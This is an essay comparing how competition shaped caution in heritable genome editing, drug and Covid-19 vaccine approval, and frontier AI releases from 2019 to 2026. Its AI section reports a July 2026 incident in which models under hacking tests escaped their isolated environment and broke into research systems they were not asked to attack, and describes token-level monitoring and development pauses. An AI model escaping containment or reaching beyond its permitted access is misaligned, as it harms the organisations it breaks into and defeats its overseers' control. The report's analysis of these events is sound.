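Within a day of the births becoming public, more than 100 Chinese scientists and scholars signed a statement denouncing the experiment, according to *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies*. Several leading researchers, including the CRISPR pioneers Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, called in *Nature* for a moratorium on heritable editing.

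On 30 December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. The embryologists received lighter sentences. The charge was practising medicine without a licence, because the 2003 guidelines carried no criminal penalty.

China then closed that gap. In 2020 it added an article on embryo and genome research to its Civil Code and created a crime of illegal genome editing and cloning of embryos. In 2023 it widened the ethical review of medical research. Guidelines issued in July 2024 call any clinical research on heritable editing "irresponsible and not allowed" for now, but say it could be permitted once scientists have resolved the safety issues and society broadly agrees. Zou and colleagues see a friendlier attitude to innovation in these guidelines than in earlier rules.

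China imprisoned the scientist who had given it the lead in heritable genome editing, and made repeating his experiment a crime. If rivalry between states had been driving the technology, we might have expected China to protect its lead. Its response is fairly good evidence for the choice account, although China had little to lose by giving up the lead, which had brought it foreign condemnation and no obvious economic or military advantage.

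### The call for a ten-year halt

Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist who edited embryos in the laboratory at Oregon Health & Science University, told Undark that for years he saw no sign that anyone wanted to take the technique into clinics, but that "suddenly, in 2025," several companies wanted to.

That May, three organisations asked for a ten-year global moratorium: the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy, and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, which represents more than 400 companies, research institutions and patient groups. *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, 2025) gives their reasons as unproven safety, no compelling medical need, and a lack of ethical agreement and adequate regulation. They also wanted stronger legal bans, no academic or financial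 rewards for unsanctioned work, and restricted access to the necessary equipment.

The call has no legal force. Its sponsors also have interests to protect. Many of their members develop treatments for patients who are already born, and the sponsors warned that a premature attempt at heritable editing could damage the whole field's credibility. But their safety argument does not depend on these interests, and the evidence on mosaicism supports it.

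In November 2025, the three groups repeated the call in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, citing news of commercial efforts. Smith and Hunt made the case again in August 2026 in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*.

### The companies

Manhattan Project, soon renamed Manhattan Genomics, was the first company to announce its plans openly. Its co-founder Cathy Tie, an entrepreneur who had been He Jiankui's partner, promised to work "in the light, with transparency", as NPR (2025) reported. The company stopped work at the end of 2025. Tie blamed a conflict with her co-founder, Eriona Hysolli. Hysolli said they had split over an entity Tie had set up in the Cayman Islands.

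In March 2026 Tie launched a successor, Origin Genomics, which promised to operate only in the United States, under independent ethics oversight and within the law. But Tie has pointed to state "right to try" laws as a way around the federal restrictions, according to *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*, a hostile article in Biopolitical Times from a group critical of embryo editing. In September the company was testing its technology on cells in New York (Stein 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*).

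Preventive, based in San Francisco, has far more money. Its founder, the gene-editing scientist Lucas Harrington, announced about $30 million in funding in October 2025, the largest known investment in the field at the time. The investors include Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and Oliver Mulherin, the husband of OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman (Piquard (2026), in *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies*).

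Harrington says that Preventive will not bring a baby to term until its research has shown that the technology is safe. The *Wall Street Journal* reporter Katherine Long told KQED that executives had privately claimed to have found an interested couple with a genetic disease. Harrington called this inaccurate. The *Journal* also reported that the company was considering work outside the United States, possibly in the United Arab Emirates.

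A third company, Bootstrap Bio, was seeking investors in June 2025. It hopes to enhance desirable traits as well as prevent disease, according to Bloomberg's *‘Superbabies’ Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* (2025). One of its founders has talked of testing gene editing on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated economic zone in Honduras.

None of these companies is known to have started a pregnancy. The most detailed recent evidence on the technique comes from Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University, which reported in 2026 that it had used base editing, one of the more accurate tools, on human embryos it never meant to implant. The team found no large deletions or chromosomal abnormalities, but most of the edited embryos were mosaics, and embryos stopped developing when the team delivered the editing machinery as RNA instead of protein. The team called clinical use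 premature.

Even this laboratory work alarmed some colleagues. Alexis Komor of the University of California, San Diego, told Scientific American that a "gentleman's agreement" had limited embryo editing in American universities, and that the Columbia team may have broken it (*Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*). Egli disagrees that the work opens the way to enhancement. He argues that the toxicity he found would be unjustifiable without a medical need.

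### Was there much to resist?

The only publicly known births from edited embryos are still those from He Jiankui's experiment. The eight years without another are weak evidence that the norm works, because for most of that time scientists had little reason to break it. The tools were unreliable, hardly any patients needed them, and nobody else could win recognition for being first. The norm failed in the one known case where a scientist had the means and wanted that recognition badly enough.

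Requiring formal permission has sometimes worked better. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov proposed editing embryos to prevent inherited deafness, and argued that parents should decide whether to go ahead. Russian authorities did not approve the experiment, and Zou and colleagues report that he has not carried it out. The American ban also seems to be holding companies back. If it weren't, they would have little reason to consider working in Honduras or the Emirates, or to lobby Congress as Manhattan Genomics did.

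The commercial incentive could grow. Harrington has estimated that embryo editing might one day cost only a few thousand dollars, whereas gene therapies for living patients often cost millions. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who advises Preventive, would start with couples who have no healthy embryos, but thinks it reasonable to include those with only a few if editing proves safe. Max Berry, co-founder of the company Nucleostream, told a meeting in Berkeley in 2025 that the disease market was negligible and that people really wanted smarter or taller children.

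That market could produce a race among parents. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, expects that many parents would edit their children reluctantly, because others were doing it. But experts doubt that editing could raise intelligence much, because so many genes influence it.

The companies' behaviour in America will reveal little about how cautious they are while the law forbids them to go further. Their behaviour in a country that allows implantation would be much better evidence. If Preventive had the money, a willing couple and legal permission, and still waited until outside experts agreed that it had solved mosaicism, it would be showing caution despite a real incentive to proceed. If it relied on its own judgement and went ahead soon after a competitor announced a pregnancy, that would favour the incentive account, especially if internal records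 mentioned the competitor. If a company stopped because it ran out of money, that would not be evidence about norms, and neither is the quarrel that ended Manhattan Genomics.

In June 2025 Amato thought heritable genome editing was three to five years from being ready for clinical use, but the three gene-therapy organisations had just estimated that the necessary safety research would take much more than a decade. A company that implanted an edited embryo in 2029 would fit Amato's timetable but would be acting at least six years before the organisations expected that research to be finished.

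## Medicines: approval deadlines and the Covid-19 vaccine race

Congress bars the FDA from considering trials of edited embryos, but the agency will consider an ordinary medicine if its maker provides evidence. Companies typically spend five to ten years testing a drug in people, then submit an application that can run to 100,000 pages. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials are never approved.

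In Armstrong's model, a team that drops its precautions moves ahead of its rival. But the FDA would refuse a drug company that dropped its trials, so the company has to hurry in other ways, such as recruiting patients faster. Rivals race to apply for approval, and the FDA then decides when each of them may sell. They also share an interest in faster reviews, so some of the pressure shifts from the trials to the officials who review them.

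### Deadlines for the regulator

Before 1992, FDA reviewers could take as long as they liked over a new drug, and critics complained that sick people were waiting for medicines the agency would eventually approve. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of that year, companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and the FDA promised to decide nine in ten applications within six months for priority drugs and twelve months for the rest. The twelve-month limit fell to ten in 1997. If the agency missed its targets, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

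The deadlines clearly affected when reviewers reached their decisions. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) calculated the chance that the FDA would approve a drug in a given month if it had not already done so. For priority drugs, that chance was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and twelve times as high as in the eighth. When the deadline for standard drugs moved from twelve months to ten, the peak in their chance of approval moved with it.

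It is much harder to establish whether the hurried drugs were more dangerous. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, first studied the question with Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn in *Drug Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008). They compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. Among the near-deadline drugs, 14 per cent later left the market for safety reasons or received a black-box warning, the most serious kind a label can carry, compared with 3 per cent of the others.

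The FDA said it could not reproduce these numbers. FDA official Douglas Throckmorton objected that the vast majority of new drugs win approval at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Only 88 of the 314 drugs in Carpenter's data did. Carpenter admitted that his team had missed "four or five" black-box warnings, but said that many were also missing from the FDA's own records. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives his corrected figures as 15 per cent of the 88 near-deadline drugs and 5 per cent of the 226 others.

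Those percentages amount to roughly 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so reclassifying a few drugs can change the result substantially. The 2012 study, which followed 337 drugs, also found that drugs approved near the deadline had much higher odds of later safety problems: 3.3 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that reviewers short of time skimp on the last stage of the review, when they decide on the label's warnings and plan how to manage the drug's risks.

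FDA economists disputed this too. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli corrected what they considered errors in the data, added other possible causes, and found the link "neither robust nor statistically significant". Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors*, concluded that reviewers probably could not have foreseen most later safety problems from the data they had. If so, another month of review would not have helped. But a separate team examined 222 drugs approved from 2001 to 2010 and found significantly more safety problems among those approved near a deadline (summarised in Brennan (2017), *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*).

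The FDA was defending its record in this dispute, and Carpenter was defending his paper. Given the second team's result, the effect is probably real, though its size is uncertain. Whether or not it is, the deadlines were the same for every company, so they gave no company an advantage over its rivals. The pressure came from the industry and patients, who all wanted faster decisions, and from the FDA, which needed the fees.

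### The December rush

Regulators also hurry when nobody has set them a deadline. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, collected several thousand approvals from the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea, mostly going back to 1980. December accounted for 15 per cent of approvals in the United States and 21 per cent elsewhere, compared with about 8.5 per cent if approvals were spread evenly. Approvals also bunched in the last ten days of each month. They rose in the week before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and before the Lunar New Year only in Asia.

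Cohen and colleagues think this pattern arises because officials want to finish pending work before a break. No formal target explains it, since the FDA counts its output by a financial year that ends in September and the agencies have different review deadlines.

Drugs approved in December later drew about 20 per cent more reports of adverse effects than comparable drugs approved at other times. The European estimate is statistically strong, but the American one only just reaches the weakest conventional level of significance once the analysis allows for the disease and the year. The American result survived an adjustment for sales and use, which was needed because drugs taken by more people generate more reports. Companies do not seem to have timed their riskiest drugs to reach tired reviewers in December, since drugs submitted with a December due date had no more problems than others.

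Cohen and colleagues also estimated that the additional reports for drugs approved in December imply some 1,400 deaths a year, or up to 9,000 under other assumptions. For the lower figure, they started from the 77 drugs that American and European regulators approve in an average December. A drug approved in another month attracts about 1,200 reports, so 20 per cent more for each December drug makes about 18,500 additional reports. Of American reports, 7.6 per cent involve a death. These estimates are very rough, because a report records a suspicion and does not prove that the drug killed anyone.

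They also leave out the patients saved by earlier approval, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. If regulators are usually too strict, relaxing their standards in December might do more good than harm, although there would be no good reason to relax them only then.

The finding complicates Korzekwa's account, in which regulators go slowly because they are blamed for bad approvals but get little credit for good ones. Cohen and colleagues point out that agencies can see and boast about the number of approvals immediately, while the harm from a bad decision may take years to appear. A rejection also brings immediate complaints from the company and sometimes from patients. A regulator can therefore have reasons to hurry even when no company is pressing it for help in overtaking a rival.

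### Russia and China go first

In 2020 several governments faced the same emergency and wanted a vaccine quickly. Their vaccines went through the usual stages, first small trials to check safety and the immune response, then a Phase 3 trial in tens of thousands of people to test whether the vaccine prevented disease.

China moved first, approving CanSino's vaccine for its armed forces in June. On 22 July it began giving other experimental vaccines to people it considered at high risk, such as medical workers and border staff, which it disclosed only a month later. By November the state-owned company Sinopharm said that nearly a million people had received its vaccines. Most of them were in little immediate danger from the virus, because China had so little Covid-19 by then that its companies had to run their large trials abroad.

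On 11 August 2020 President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia had approved the world's first Covid-19 vaccine, and that one of his daughters had taken it. The state-run Gamaleya Institute had tested the vaccine on 76 people. The day before, the country's association of clinical trial organisations had asked the health ministry to wait for a large trial. The government probably refused because it wanted Russia to be first. The vaccine's backers named it Sputnik V after the Soviet satellite of 1957, and the head of the state fund that financed it compared the American reaction to the shock of hearing Sputnik's signal from space.

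The rivalry was evident again in November. Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech announced on 9 November that their vaccine was more than 90 per cent effective, based on 94 cases of Covid-19. Two days later Russia announced that its vaccine was 92 per cent effective, based on 20 cases.

| Vaccine | First permission for use outside trials | Evidence at that point | Effectiveness in the large trial |
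| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sinopharm (Beijing) | China, 22 July 2020 | Early trials in several hundred people | 78% |
| Sputnik V | Russia, 11 August 2020 | Early trials in 76 people | 92% |
| Pfizer–BioNTech | Britain, 2 December 2020 | Large trial in about 43,500 people | 95% |
| Moderna | United States, 18 December 2020 | Large trial in about 30,400 people | 94% |

Russia gained very little time by approving its vaccine first. It did so sixteen weeks before Britain approved Pfizer's, but it could initially make few doses, and the approval restricted early use. Mass vaccination in Moscow started on 5 December, three days before the first British vaccinations and nine days before the first American ones.

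The early approval may have made the vaccine harder to use later. In a poll by the Levada Center in early 2021, 62 per cent of Russians did not want Sputnik V, even though *The Lancet* had just published good results from a trial of about 22,000 people. Many Russians already distrusted vaccines and their government, so haste was probably only part of the reason. Scientists abroad also questioned inconsistencies in the data, and neither the World Health Organization nor the European regulator approved the vaccine during the pandemic.

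### The pledge and the two-month rule

American companies and officials were under pressure to produce a vaccine before the presidential election on 3 November. In August President Trump accused the "deep state" at the FDA of delaying trials until after the vote. Peter Marks, who ran the agency's vaccine division, told Reuters that he would resign if it approved a vaccine that had not been shown to be safe and effective.

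On 8 September the heads of nine companies competing for a vaccine market worth tens of billions of dollars jointly and publicly promised to wait for the results of a large trial before asking for approval. The companies were AstraZeneca, BioNTech, GlaxoSmithKline, Johnson & Johnson, Merck, Moderna, Novavax, Pfizer and Sanofi.

The companies gave up less by making this promise than it might seem. The FDA had already said in June that it expected a vaccine to prevent at least half of cases, which would have been hard to show without a large trial. The companies also needed customers, and the Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who would take a vaccine had fallen from 72 per cent in May to 51 per cent in September. A vaccine that looked like an election stunt would have been difficult to sell, and a scandal over one company's product could have hurt the others. This was close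 to a race to the top, but it depended on customers already being suspicious.

The FDA's next demand was more burdensome. It wanted companies to follow at least half of their volunteers for two months after the last dose before applying for emergency authorisation. Harmful immune reactions to a vaccine usually appear within about six weeks. In 1976 the United States had rushed to vaccinate some 45 million people against swine flu, then stopped when the vaccine appeared to be causing Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, in about one person in 100,000.

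According to press reports, White House officials held up the new guidance because it would make approval before the election practically impossible. On 6 October the FDA published the two-month standard anyway, in briefing papers for its outside advisers, and the White House then gave way. Trump called the rule a "political hit job". Ten days later Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, announced that the company would not apply before the third week of November.

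Pfizer may even have delayed favourable trial results. William Gruber, one of its senior vaccine scientists, told the news site STAT that the company had stopped testing trial samples for the virus in late October, while it discussed with the FDA whether to drop an early analysis planned for 32 cases. It resumed testing on 4 November, the day after the election, and soon had 94 cases. The pause probably did not delay the application, because Pfizer still lacked two months of safety data. It applied on 20 November and received authorisation on 11 December. That morning, according to the *Washington Post*, Trump's chief of staff told the head of the FDA, Stephen Hahn, to authorise the vaccine by the end of the day or resign. Hahn disputed that account. The agency's advisers had by then voted in favour, so any such threat could have sped up authorisation by hours at most.

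Pfizer and Moderna could accept the two-month rule more easily because it held both of them back. The Atomic Energy Commission could have placed a similar common limit on reactor size in the 1960s but did not. The FDA's rule did not bind Russia or China, but the agency did not relax it to catch up with them.

Much of the speed of Covid-19 vaccine development in 2020 came from taking financial risks rather than risks with patients' safety. Asterisk's *From Warp Speed to 100 Days* describes how Pfizer, Moderna and AstraZeneca merged stages of testing that they would normally have run one after another. Companies usually avoid this because a vaccine has a good chance of failing at each stage, and they then lose the money spent on the next one. The American government's Operation Warp Speed ordered hundreds of millions of doses in advance, so factories could start production before anyone knew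 whether the vaccines worked.

### What the trials could and could not detect

Later data revealed no safety disaster in any of these countries. Large trials of Sinopharm's vaccine and Sputnik V found no common serious side effects. Early recipients in Russia and China were apparently not harmed in large numbers, but officials could not have known this from data on 76 volunteers.

Even the largest trials missed rare harms. If nobody in a group has a side effect, its true rate could still be as high as about three divided by the size of the group. Half of Moderna's 30,420 volunteers received the vaccine, so the trial could have missed a side effect that affected one person in 5,000. In 2021 doctors found that the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines sometimes caused inflammation of the heart, mostly in young men. Among American boys of 16 and 17 it affected about one in 10,000 after the second Pfizer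 dose, and most recovered quickly. Johnson & Johnson's vaccine caused a dangerous clotting disorder in roughly one in 300,000 people. The FDA paused its use for ten days in April 2021 and, after nine deaths, restricted it the next year.

Longer follow-up would probably have revealed neither problem, because the trials had too few volunteers. The two-month rule could detect only more common reactions, and these vaccines turned out to cause none serious enough to stop approval. The rule was still a reasonable precaution when the FDA planned to offer the vaccines to hundreds of millions of healthy people. It may also have helped public confidence. The share of Americans willing to be vaccinated had recovered to 60 per cent by late November, although the good trial results must account for some of the recovery.

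More than 50,000 Americans died of Covid-19 in the 32 days between Pfizer's announcement that its vaccine worked and the FDA's authorisation. Earlier approval would have saved only a fraction of them, because there were few doses and the vaccine takes weeks to give full protection. But the first doses went largely to care homes and hospitals, where the danger was greatest, so even a short precautionary delay probably led to avoidable deaths.

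### Infecting volunteers on purpose

*Medical Challenge Trials* explains that in an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers have to wait for volunteers to catch the disease in daily life. In a human challenge trial, they infect volunteers deliberately, so they need far fewer people and can finish in about two months. The FDA approved a cholera vaccine tested this way in 2016, according to PharmaVoice. IFP, an American think tank that campaigns for faster innovation, cites a review of challenge trials since 1980 that found no deaths and 24 serious adverse events among more than 15,000 participants.

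More than 38,000 people from 166 countries volunteered for Covid-19 challenge trials through the campaign group 1Day Sooner. In a history of the debate, Rosenheck writes that a British consortium, the American NIH, and Johnson & Johnson with a Dutch university hospital all prepared to run such trials and made virus for them. Only the British consortium went ahead. It infected the first of 36 young adults in March 2021, three months after mass vaccination began, and none became seriously ill. The study was meant to find a suitable dose of virus and did not test a vaccine.

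The main objection to challenge trials in 2020 was that doctors knew too little about the disease and had no reliable treatment for a volunteer who became very ill. In *Vaccine Challenge Trials Present Ethical Issues to IRBs, HRPPs*, Kimmelman, of McGill University in Montreal, asked whether researchers should wait until they had both. Institutional review boards, the ethics committees that must approve American medical research, have incentives that favor caution as strongly as those of the regulators Korzekwa describes, and researchers cannot appeal their decisions. AI Impacts gives this as the chief explanation for the delay, but it does not name a board that refused a Covid-19 challenge trial, so the boards may have delayed trials mainly by discouraging researchers from proposing them.

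Jeffrey Heninger, who wrote the AI Impacts case study, estimates that challenge trials could have brought vaccines forward by two months. He uses an estimate that the pandemic cost the United States $10 trillion to $22 trillion and killed 1.1 million to 1.4 million people there over 25 months. Two months' share of that is $0.8 trillion to $1.8 trillion and about 90,000 to 110,000 lives. When he compares American deaths in the years before and after vaccines became widely available, he gets only 20,000 lives. For the whole world, AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives a range of $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives.

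The two-month estimate is optimistic because Heninger assumes that researchers could have finished preparing by July 2020, only four months after the scale of the crisis became clear. He also reports that preparation usually takes at least 12 to 18 months, but could take as little as eight. An eight-month effort begun in March would have been ready in November, just as Pfizer got its results from an ordinary trial. Heninger also offers a faster plan, in which volunteers would have spent time with someone who had Covid-19. He thinks this might have saved six months, but calls the estimate very speculative.

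The two-month safety rule would also have reduced the gain. Less than two weeks after Pfizer's large trial established that the vaccine worked, enough volunteers had completed their follow-up. A challenge trial with the same result in September would not have allowed Pfizer to apply earlier unless the company had also enrolled its safety volunteers sooner or the FDA had accepted less follow-up. Another weakness of the worldwide figure is that most countries were still waiting for doses long after the first approvals.

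### Did any company stand to gain?

Heninger thinks that Pfizer or Moderna could probably have made billions of dollars more by launching two months earlier. Both took in tens of billions from their vaccines, at profit margins of 25 to 60 per cent. Korzekwa, reviewing the same case for AI Impacts, is less sure, because demand was not changing that quickly. Governments had already ordered more doses than the factories could make in the first months. An earlier approval would have let a company deliver those orders sooner, but not necessarily sell more in total.

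A challenge trial was also a poor way to beat a rival. Someone first had to pay to develop a safe dose of virus, and competitors could then have used the same method. IFP notes that it is unclear how regulators would use the results, which makes the commercial value of such a study hard to estimate. If a volunteer had died, the company would have taken the blame. The companies therefore had a modest incentive to run challenge trials and several reasons not to, while most of the benefit would have gone to people who might otherwise have caught the virus. Since competition did not push the companies very hard towards the faster method, it is doubtful that they were resisting much temptation.

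The ethical caution looks worse when one compares the risks. By the summer of 2020 researchers estimated that Covid-19 killed about one in 10,000 of the people in their mid-twenties who caught it. A trial that infected 100 such volunteers would have had about a 1 per cent chance of killing one of them. Heninger's lowest estimate is that getting the vaccines out two months earlier would have saved 20,000 American lives, so even a one-in-a-hundred chance of doing so would have saved 200 lives on average. The review boards' job was to protect the volunteers, and their members did not have to answer for the people who died waiting for a vaccine.

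## Frontier AI companies, 2019 to 2026

American AI companies decide for themselves when to release a new model, whereas drug companies need the FDA's permission to sell a medicine. The frontier companies, which build the most capable models, compete for customers, investors and a small pool of researchers. Since 2019 they have delayed or withheld models several times, usually citing safety. Outsiders know about these decisions mainly from company announcements and press reports, so there is less evidence about motives than there is for reactors or airliners, where private letters and memos have come to light.

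### GPT-2, LaMDA and Claude

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue any passage a user typed, but published only a small version. OpenAI said people might use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam or to impersonate others online. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model on 5 November.

OpenAI used the delay to collect evidence. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the text from each version. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, barely more than the 6.72 for the version OpenAI had released in August. OpenAI also reported no strong evidence of misuse up to that point.

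OpenAI lost little by delaying GPT-2, because it was not selling the model. In August two recent graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of the full model, made with about $50,000 worth of computing, and in September the software company Salesforce released a model of similar size. With these models available, withholding GPT-2 protected hardly anyone by November.

Google held back for longer and had more at stake. In May 2021 it demonstrated LaMDA, a conversational model, but did not open it to the public. Two of its developers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, pressed for a release. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that executives refused because the system did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Both men left and founded a chatbot company. Google also had a commercial reason to wait. It earned most of its money from search advertising,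 and a chatbot that answered questions directly might reduce searches.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In December, Google executives still told staff that a company of Google's size had more reputation to lose than a start-up and should move more carefully. On 6 February 2023, Google announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA. The next day Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, added a chatbot to its Bing search engine. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google, "I want people to know that we made them dance."

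Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March 2023, sixteen weeks after ChatGPT appeared. According to Bloomberg, a senior manager had overruled a risk evaluation in which members of her team concluded that Bard was not ready. The faults of such systems, which Google had known about for years, persisted, but a rival was now winning users. This case therefore strongly supports the incentive account.

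Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, timed the release of its first model according to what its rivals had made public. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company explained that it began to deploy Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Releasing it in 2022 would have pushed other companies to go faster. By waiting, Anthropic may have given up the success that ChatGPT then had, though hardly anyone expected a chatbot to become so popular.

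Later that March, an open letter called for a six-month pause in developing more powerful models. Its signatories included Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, according to Gizmodo. The leading companies did not stop, and in July Musk launched a rival, xAI. By contrast, several of the biologists who called for a moratorium in 1974 led the work they wanted to halt, so they could begin by stopping it themselves.

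### Rivals in the companies' safety rules

Frontier AI companies wrote rules for themselves. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December with its Preparedness Framework. Each company listed dangerous capabilities and the safeguards it would need before developing or deploying its models further.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI looks for capabilities that could contribute to thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or to hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a model reaches the "High" level, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level could be dangerous even before its release, so OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had worked out what safeguards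 such a model would need.

OpenAI also considered what it would do if a rival released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. If it could confirm this, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area". It set three conditions. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI must announce it publicly, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's. OpenAI included the last condition "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

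OpenAI's third condition forbids the undercutting that drives the race in Armstrong's model. Companies that kept the same promise could not undercut one another, but they could all still lower their safeguards until they were only slightly safer than the least careful company, which might have promised nothing. OpenAI's internal reviewers also consider the risk from other companies' models whenever they judge whether its own safeguards are sufficient. A careless rival could therefore influence a decision even if OpenAI never formally lowered its requirements.

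Anthropic has broadened the conditions under which it would relax its safety rules. In 2023 it said it would loosen them only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024 it said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the American government to regulate.

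In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause the training of models that it could not adequately control, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It explained in its new policy that if one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "that could result in a world that is less safe".

Any company can make this argument about its rivals, and it is most convenient for one that wants to continue, but it may still be right. In Gan's model, when one company slows down, its rivals slow down too, but by less, so a careful company that stops could lose its lead to a careless one. Whether Anthropic's claim holds depends on who would take the lead, how careless they are, and how long the pause lasts. A pause of a few weeks would hardly change which company was ahead.

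### Mythos: restricted in April, followed by a public model in June

In April 2026, two months after changing its policy, Anthropic nevertheless held back its best model, Claude Mythos Preview. It announced the model but said it would not put it on general sale because the model's hacking ability had improved so sharply. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own software before attackers had comparable tools.

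On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product manager, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with this release.

In Armstrong's model, a leader with a large lead keeps its precautions, so Anthropic's decision would fit the model if Mythos was well ahead of its rivals. The announcement also had some commercial value, because a company that says its product is too powerful to sell gets a lot of free publicity.

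Anthropic still gave up about two months of general sales and accepted safeguards that would sometimes annoy legitimate customers, but it continued developing stronger models.

In June Anthropic also published evidence that AI was speeding up the development of its successors. According to Gizmodo, the company argued that slowing AI development worldwide "would likely be a good thing" if it were possible. Selling a new model while asking everyone to slow down is consistent if the company believes it would achieve nothing by slowing down alone, but a company that only wanted to appear responsible could have done the same.

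### OpenAI pauses part of its work

In July, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, with their usual safeguards reduced. The models got out of their isolated test environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not told them to attack Hugging Face. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), nobody was monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated it.

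On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to help build tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the signatories. The signatories' main point about competition, according to The Decoder, was that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped with the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

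OpenAI then slowed down alone. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On 18 August it disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning training for two weeks on the models it meant to deploy next. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* stated that the company's largest planned training run "remains on hold" while it tested smaller models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused development for safety reasons.

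Its main rival, Anthropic, had taken the opposite position four days earlier. It published a 186-page risk report and said that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described there. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that this was unusual, because Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious of the two, and that neither company was stopping.

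OpenAI's new monitoring may hold the company back more than the pause. It checks every token, or fragment of text, that a model processes, and should raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. Constantin reports that this adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed. Computing power is one of the main ways AI companies compete, so OpenAI accepted a lasting disadvantage unless its rivals adopted similar monitoring.

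OpenAI was partly keeping an old promise. Its framework required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards, but it stopped only some of the work on Astra. In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it began the revision in August 2026, after Astra had probably reached that level. Anthropic had changed its own promise that February. Rules are a weak restraint if a company can rewrite them as soon as they become burdensome, even if the revision improves them.

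OpenAI had other reasons to slow down besides the promise. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused. The company's head of safety systems and several other senior safety staff had already gone. Competition for staff can reward caution if researchers refuse to work for a reckless company, much as competition for customers does when buyers care about safety. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it reasons both to hurry and to avoid another embarrassing breach.

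According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team remains.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first Critical model. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Within days, OpenAI released it as GPT-6 Astra with stronger safeguards, no more than five weeks after the first announcement.

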